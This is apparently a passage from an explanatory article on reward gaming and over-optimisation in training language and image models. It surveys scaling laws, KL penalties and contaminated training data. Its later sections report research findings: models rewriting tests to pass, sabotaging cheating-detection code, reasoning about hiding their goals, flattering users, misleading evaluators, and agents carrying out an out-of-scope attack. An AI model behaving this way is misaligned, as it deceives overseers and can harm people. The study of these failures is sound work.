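Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy on lettering from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat imitation, weighted imitation and DPO by a large margin. Without the KL penalty, the task scores were almost the same, but the pictures in these two tasks were worse.

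Later versions mostly improve efficiency. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a successor, TempFlow-GRPO, that reached 97% on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600 to reach 95%. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DDPO, Flow-GRPO and many related methods have the same kind of optimum as in text, the base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the direction towards it. If the scorer is a differentiable network, training can use the gradient of its score with respect to the image, which gives a less noisy signal than trial and error, but object counts and unit tests provide no such gradient.

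Giving every sampling step the same credit can also fail, as it can with tokens. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) used a reward weighted 80% on legible lettering and 20% on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. Flow-GRPO, which credits all sampling steps equally, broke down after about 500 training steps, while a version that assigned credit to each sampling step separately kept improving.

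### Learning from prompts that never succeed

The model can only learn from differences among the samples in a group. If each sample for a prompt succeeds with probability p, all G samples in the group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a group of 24, this is 1.5% when p is 0.16 but 79% when p is 0.01. A language model can at least learn to spread its probability more widely. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, point out that a flow model can't do this, because the network sets only the mean of each step and the size of the noise is fixed.

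Even so, prompts that never succeed can improve. Zhang and Liu tested the published Flow-GRPO model on prompts that it had not seen in training. On 31 prompts about spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. They attribute this to the model using the same weights for every prompt, so that successes on some prompts correct its tendency to ignore words like "left of" on others. Training with the KL penalty did not help when the fault was specific to one word. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector counted as a teddy bear, and the trained model still did the same. Black and colleagues saw similar transfer in 2023, when "a dolphin riding a bike" improved from a success rate of zero.

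### A scorer in place of examples

Reinforcement learning doesn't need good outputs before training starts, as imitation does. It needs only a scorer that can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Nobody had to collect pictures of dolphins on bicycles, for example, to train a model to draw them. But the model produces its training outputs during training, so a developer can't inspect them all in advance, as they could with references for imitation. The scorer also has to rate outputs unlike any it was fitted to.

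Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers to the three-answer prompt, all sampled from the base model. Only about 20 pairs will include C. If the reward model gets C wrong and β is 0.02, more than 99% of the trained policy's answers will be C, so nearly all of its reward will depend on what the reward model learned from those 20 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near outputs where the reward model is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* tested another approach, in which the reward model is continually retrained on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

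## How proxy rewards are gamed, and how much

Measuring reward gaming means comparing the proxy reward with true quality, which is expensive because people must judge outputs from many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised the language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

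The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this later stage *over-optimisation*.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy by reinforcement learning and also by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the network, but the answers it keeps follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula.

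Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples,

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

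For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. If there are no ties, the result is the same for every reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The base model scores zero. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model. The larger β is, the sooner the proxy's errors outweigh its benefits.

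For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at the peak, though one caption in the paper gives it as the highest score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.72 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

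The table applies the best-of-n law with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples, n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this case, best-of-n sampling achieves about four fifths of the possible gain with 16 samples. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, over-optimisation takes far more samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion.

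Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update builds on earlier ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, also invented, the gold score peaks at 1.55 when the KL is 106. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n but reached a higher peak. A KL value that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

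The laws describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was an answer describing a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model.

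Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on results with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant, so nearly all the improvement came from the smaller β. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.15 to 0.12 would raise the peak from 1.5 to 2.8 and more than double the distance at which it occurs. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

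A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence from the initial policy. It limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping early would, and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then expected quality rises with the proxy score at the rate

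Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a real gain in quality. The other half comes from selecting outputs that the proxy happens to overrate, but true quality never falls in this simple model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. One example is a learned bias towards long answers, like that of the emotional-support chatbot's reward model.

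Retraining the reward model on new outputs should therefore delay the peak. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the law predicts a gain of βd log k in the gold score. This assumes that the distances add up and the constants stay the same across stages. The prediction can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit.

### The same curve without a reward model

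In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model, and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

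With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the models did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but a curve quadratic in d fitted about as well as the law.

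In DPO, the cause differs from that in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy never submits new answers to a scorer. Suppose the data only compares answers A and B, and people prefer each equally often. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, relative to the same ratio in the base model. A policy that gives nearly all its probability to a third answer, C, has as low a loss as one that never gives C, as long as both have the right ratio of A to B. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so there are many answers like C.

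Training metrics were poor indicators of over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the policy's implied reward in predicting people's choices had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries. Adding a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

Gao and colleagues' laws describe typical reward models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error.

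An error is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The base model then makes an error above 1,000 in one output out of a million. If a new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence is roughly

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) − 0.01 = 0.08

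The table compares this with a light-tailed error, for which the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ.

| Chance of an error above t | t | New share of such outputs | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same gain in reward while its KL shrinks towards zero, so no fixed penalty on KL is enough to prevent this. Nearly all the policy's answers are still ordinary, so their true quality hardly differs from the base model's, despite the high reward. With the light tail, a policy needs a KL of at least 7.6 to achieve a gain of 10.

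The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalizing constant is infinite for every value of β.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, reward models that favour long answers make errors that depend on the same features as quality.

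They found no clear sign of heavy tails in their tests. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, had a roughly bell-shaped distribution across 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring token sequences turned up one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. If a model produced that sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL of 13.35. But the tests used small reward models from several years ago, and a newer reward, such as a program's measured speed, could have quite different tails.

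Even with a suitable tail, the policy would have to sample the extreme outputs during training for this failure to occur. Kwa and colleagues describe the harmful policies only as possible results of training. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but training can still exploit the reward in other ways.

### Legible lettering and worse pictures

The reward for rendering text in images lies between 0 and 1, so it has no heavy tail. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward for 600 steps, then scored the images with models that had not been used as rewards in training. One of these, HPSv3, predicts which image people would prefer, as PickScore does.

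| Training | Legibility | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.52 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 4.67 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.57 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 4.88 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.64 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 5.08 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 5.07 |

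Without a penalty, legibility rose by 0.35 and every other score fell. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The lower GenEval score means the model got worse at counting and placing objects. Training on GenEval had a similar effect, raising that score from 0.63 to 0.95 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can amplify noise in the scores. Leaving out this division helped a little. An ordinary KL penalty kept the pictures from degrading, but left legibility 0.06 lower after the same number of steps. Flow-GRPO reported almost no such drop, so the penalty may mainly slow learning.

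GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images. It picks those that rank much higher in their batch on legibility than on two other scores, since a large gap suggests that the legibility score is misleading. It also periodically resets the base model to the current policy, so that the penalty does not hold back further progress, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

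GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic model in the table to pick the images, so the aesthetic score is not an independent test of the method. PickScore and HPSv3 are independent tests, and both ended close to their starting values. After 1,400 steps, legibility had reached 0.96 but HPSv3 had slipped to 9.51, so some decline may remain. All these scores come from models, and the comparison did not include ratings by people, whose judgment is the real standard.

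### "Okay" and "galactic"

Rewards learned from human preferences show the same pattern in text. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements for counselling and from readers' preferences for stories. In both cases the reward kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then declined, from 3.69 to 3.37 on a six-point scale for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 for stories.

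The outputs suggest how this happened. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when many replies do it, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time has no basis for penalizing it.

The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the reasoning before the stories, mentions of the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

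Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 outputs with their scores, looks for recurring faults that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one penalty to a list. Another model checks every output against the current list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
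|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize gave better results on both benchmarks even though its outputs scored lower on the reward model. The benchmark scores still fell slightly after their peaks, so Dynalize reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Language models also scored the benchmarks, and the main judge was the model that had proposed the penalties. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and also scored Dynalize higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. One of the five counselling criteria covers repeated phrases and formulaic replies, which the penalties target. That criterion accounts for about half of the decline under the reward model alone, but scores on the other four also fell, and Dynalize finished ahead on all of them.

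Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. The new pairs contrasted good replies with replies showing the bad habits they had found. When they restarted training with the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the replies showed mostly different bad habits. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, against 78.5% for the old one. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once and did not update it as the policy changed, so their result does not refute Gao and colleagues' prediction about repeated retraining.

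Training on whole conversations did not help either. The reward model's input then included the earlier replies that had used the same phrases, but the benchmark score still fell as the reward rose.

### When people are the proxy

A reward can also fail because people approve of the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

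Tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Gao and colleagues excluded this kind of failure from their experiment by treating the gold model's choices as correct by definition. They name this omission as the main limitation of their work and cite an early case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

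*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in text. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models convinced people more often but did not solve more of the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on the passage questions and 18% on the programming problems.

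Critics have disputed the experiment's setup, and the result does depend on it. If training gives a model no realistic way to become more accurate, the model can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. Evaluators with more time, or with tools for checking answers, would also catch more mistakes. The experiment shows that models can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but its percentages may not apply to commercial training. It also doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, since reinforcement would favour convincing mistakes over obvious ones even without that intent.

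### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

So far the damage has mostly affected the task being trained. A model that learns to cheat on one task may also start to behave badly elsewhere, which would be more serious. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind used to train Anthropic's own models.

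As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study, such failures can arise from ordinary optimisation, without an adversary. That is broadly fair, but the researchers had told this model about the exploits beforehand, so the experiment does not show how often a model would find them unaided.

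In one variation, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, and the wider misconduct almost disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The newspaper reports that Anthropic already uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to ignore people's wishes more generally when the cheating is forbidden, but not when it is allowed. However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model in the same way.

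In August 2026, Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a narrower effect, with misconduct mostly limited to settings in which the model was being graded. The two results are compatible if models can learn either a general disposition to misbehave or a rule that applies only to tests, depending on how they learn to cheat. A rule that applies only to tests would do less harm in ordinary use, but a model may not always be able to tell whether it is being graded.

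Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also found limited spread. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave it problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On a set of short programming problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a set based on real software projects and on written tasks with an exploitable marking scheme. The model had already cheated often on the written tasks, which left less room for an increase there.

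Before this training, the researchers had taught some copies of the model a list of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on the programming problems, even when training continued to reward following the rules. On the written tasks, which were least like the training, they cheated less than the original model. The rules therefore seem to have limited the spread of cheating to other tasks more than they limited cheating on the programming problems.

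A separate experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests phrased as mathematics problems and penalised harmful answers to requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% for the mathematical phrasing but had hardly risen for the same requests in plain language. Because of the penalty, this difference was partly deliberate. On an unrelated test, the copies that had learned the rules were barely more dishonest than the original model.

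In 92% of their harmful answers, those copies reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. After the training that rewarded cheating, automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards conflicting with a model's rules may have contributed to recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the permitted scope, but still carried it out. They did so during a graded evaluation, so misconduct that occurs only in graded settings can still harm people outside them.

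## How far imitation resists gaming

In nearly all of these cases, a scorer rated the policy's outputs, and training moved the policy towards whatever the scorer overrated. Imitation training has no scorer and takes no samples from the policy. Its loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of the references. In the three-answer example, people never give the bad answer C, so further imitation lowers its share no matter how highly a proxy rates it.

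Imitation also copies faults at about their rate in the references. If 1% of the references contain a fault, the policy with the lowest loss produces it in 1% of its outputs. Reinforcement learning on a proxy that overrates the fault can raise that rate from 1% to more than 99%, as it does for C at β = 0.02.

But this argument only compares the policy with its references, and it assumes that the network fits them closely. It doesn't show that the references are good, or account for how developers chose them or what they do with the imitator afterwards.

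### References that contain cheating

A model can learn to game rewards by imitation, without receiving any reward. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a dataset made up mostly of hand-picked examples of reward hacking. The tasks were harmless, but according to the paper's subtitle, the hacking generalised to misaligned behaviour. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran a similar test after making no progress with reinforcement learning. *Investigating reward hacking* describes how the group fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, gpt-oss-20b still used an exploit in about 25% of cases.

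*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a little cheating gets into a dataset by accident, unlike the datasets above, which were full of it by design. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test that checks its answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, so a model that rewrites the test can get the proxy reward without the true one.

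The references came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which wrote about 16,000 solutions. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had told it to. The researchers then kept every solution that passed its test, a filter many developers use. This left 15,599 solutions, about 1.2% of which were cheats. A filter based on the proxy can't remove these cheats because they pass the test.

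As the argument predicts, the models cheated on almost none of the puzzles after imitation alone. But during later reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, most learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and hardly cheated even after imitating the contaminated references.

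Cheating earned no more than honest work, because both score 1. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions. If the model solves a puzzle honestly 30% of the time and cheats 1.2% of the time, only about 4% of its successes would then be cheats. If it cheats at the same rate but solves the puzzle honestly only 0.01% of the time, 99% would be. Cheating may have taken over because hard puzzles reinforced it first, and it then spread because the same edit to the test file works on every puzzle.

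The references also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that learned to cheat from reinforcement alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 3% to 38% over the two stages of training. An automatic monitor judged which solutions gamed the tests, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

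When Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to remove cheating references before imitation, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. This filter needs a reliable check of each reference, but only once and on a fixed collection. Such a check is possible for puzzles but often not for essays or large software projects.

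### Clean answers, suspicious reasoning

Removing every cheat from the training data may still not prevent gaming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating one particular input as a special case. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it special-cased 28% of the time.

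The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and their own inspection to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems from the same source, the fine-tuned model cheated more than before. When they kept the system prompt during training, it cheated less.

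The difference probably lies in the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered a workaround for the wrong test, decided to write the correct logic first, and then wrote a correct function. Such thoughts are expected with the original system prompt but unusual without it, and imitation makes them more common when the prompt is absent.

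Suppose, with invented figures, that a model plans to satisfy the tests in 10% of its attempts and cheats in half of those, so it cheats in 5% of all attempts. If fine-tuning makes it plan this way in 32% of attempts but cheat in only 30% of those, the overall cheating rate rises to 9.6%. A perfect imitator would never cheat, because none of the references does. So the result doesn't contradict the argument about the lowest loss, but it shows that training on a small set of references can end far from that minimum.

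Results with other models fit this explanation. Training on the same 146 solutions, again without the system prompt, increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training. For those two, the honest endings may have mattered more than the extra thoughts about tests. In every model, leaving out the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this kind of programming task, and they don't think the mechanism explains why current commercial models cheat. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

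References can also pass on traits that no reader could find in them. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

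The trait can also be harmful. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes students that learned from the records of a software agent with a preference for destructive actions such as deleting files. After a keyword filter, a language model checked 1,200 records and removed one. Average transfer across three training runs was 35.5% before this extra check and 41.8% after it. One run accounts for the whole increase, so it is probably noise, but the check didn't reduce transfer.

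The transfer seems to depend on the two models being closely related. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not occur when teacher and student come from different base models, although *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* describes the evidence as mixed. Developers who train a model on outputs from its own family therefore have the most reason to check how the teacher behaves as well as read its outputs. They can also use a KL penalty during fine-tuning to keep the student close to its base model. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), such a penalty greatly reduced the transfer while preserving most of the task gains, and it worked better early in training than late.

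### Choosing the references by score

Developers often generate several outputs, keep the ones with the highest scores, and train the model to imitate them. This selection optimises the score, even though the loss is still cross-entropy with no reward term. The effect becomes clear over repeated rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) considers people who generate a few images, pick a favourite and post it online, where it becomes training data for the next model. It assumes that someone choosing among K outputs picks each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's score. If K is large and the next model imitates the picks perfectly, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the factor is exp(tr). The result is the best policy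 under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection and imitation are equivalent to reinforcement learning with β = 0.1.

Always keeping the highest-scoring sample has a stronger effect. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that taking the best of N samples from a model that already imitates the best of N is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original model. M rounds are equivalent to taking the best of Nᴹ. The table applies both rules to the three-answer example, in which C has the highest proxy score and the base model gives it 1% of the time.

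| Rounds of selection and imitation | C's share, keeping the best of 4 | C's share, picking in proportion to exp(r), large K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 2.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 6.9% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

In each round, the imitator copies its references faithfully, and the proxy's error enters through the choice of references. A single round with few candidates does little damage, because keeping the best of N can make an output at most N times as common. Selection depends only on how the candidates rank, so an output whose score is a million points too high gains no more than one that barely wins. This avoids the failure that Kwa and colleagues described for rewards with enormous errors. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes their method harder to game, but they warn that too large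 an N leads to over-optimisation.

Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and learned from 2,500 of them, selected using a score. When the score was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. This score isn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is presumably more confident about some classes than others.

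Keeping some original data in every round limits the drift. If selected outputs make up a share s of the training data, and s is less than 1/K, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

log[(1 − s) / (1 − sK)]

With four candidates and a mixture that is one fifth selected outputs, the limit is log 4, or about 1.39. In the three-answer example, if people always keep the best of four, C settles at 3.3% with this mixture. When selected outputs make up half the mixture, the condition fails and C settles at 46%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence score, a mixture with one third selected images kept the classes roughly even, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

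### The imitator as an anchor

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to keep the policy close to how people behave by keeping it close to the base model, which imitates people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator of people does not ensure that the policy behaves like people.

Their simplest argument is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances ensures that two points close to a third are close to each other. Let τ be the trusted human behaviour, β₀ the base model that imitates it, and π the policy after reinforcement learning. Imitation makes KL(τ ‖ β₀) small and the penalty keeps KL(π ‖ β₀) small, but KL(π ‖ τ) can still be large. If people never give C and the base model gives it 1% of the time, KL(τ ‖ β₀) is only 0.01. For a policy identical to the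 base model, KL(π ‖ β₀) is zero but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the policy sometimes gives C and people never do. Even for a policy that gives C half the time, KL(π ‖ β₀) is only 1.6.

A better imitator would give C less probability, which increases the policy's penalty for using it. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how much a better imitator can help. They consider an ideal imitator, ξ, that assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating the human behaviour. A program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, and the weights then change as data comes in. This scheme is called *Solomonoff induction*. The theorem concerns an agent that acts and observes over one long lifetime and maximises a proxy utility, U, that lies between 0 and 1.

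Let E be an event that has never happened before, and suppose that it happens now, after the history h. For any value v below the highest utility the agent could expect, there is a policy π that expects more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / log 2

K stands for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.

- K(U) is the length of a program that computes the utility. If the utility is just the sum of the rewards received, this program is very short.
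- K(E) is the length of a program that recognises the event. It is small for an event with a simple description.
- K(v · ξ(h)) is the length of a program that outputs one number, the target value v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The search for a good policy needs this number. Since v is adjustable, one can often choose it so that the product is simple, perhaps at a small cost in utility.
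- d is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies and a few instructions. It does not depend on the event or on how long the agent acts.

The limit does not depend on how careful the people were or how much of their behaviour the imitator saw. In the proof, any program that fits the human data has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then follows the high-utility policy. The twin needs only the extra code counted in the formula. If that code is 20 bits long, the twin starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of past data can distinguish them.

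Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a one-in-a-million chance to the possibility that people now start maximising the proxy. A policy that does exactly this has a KL of at most log(1,000,000), about 14, for the rest of its lifetime. Most of the cost comes at the start, because after a few such actions the imitator itself comes to expect more of them. (The proof gives a limit of the extra bits multiplied by log 2, if the logarithms are natural. The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which gives a larger limit that also holds.)

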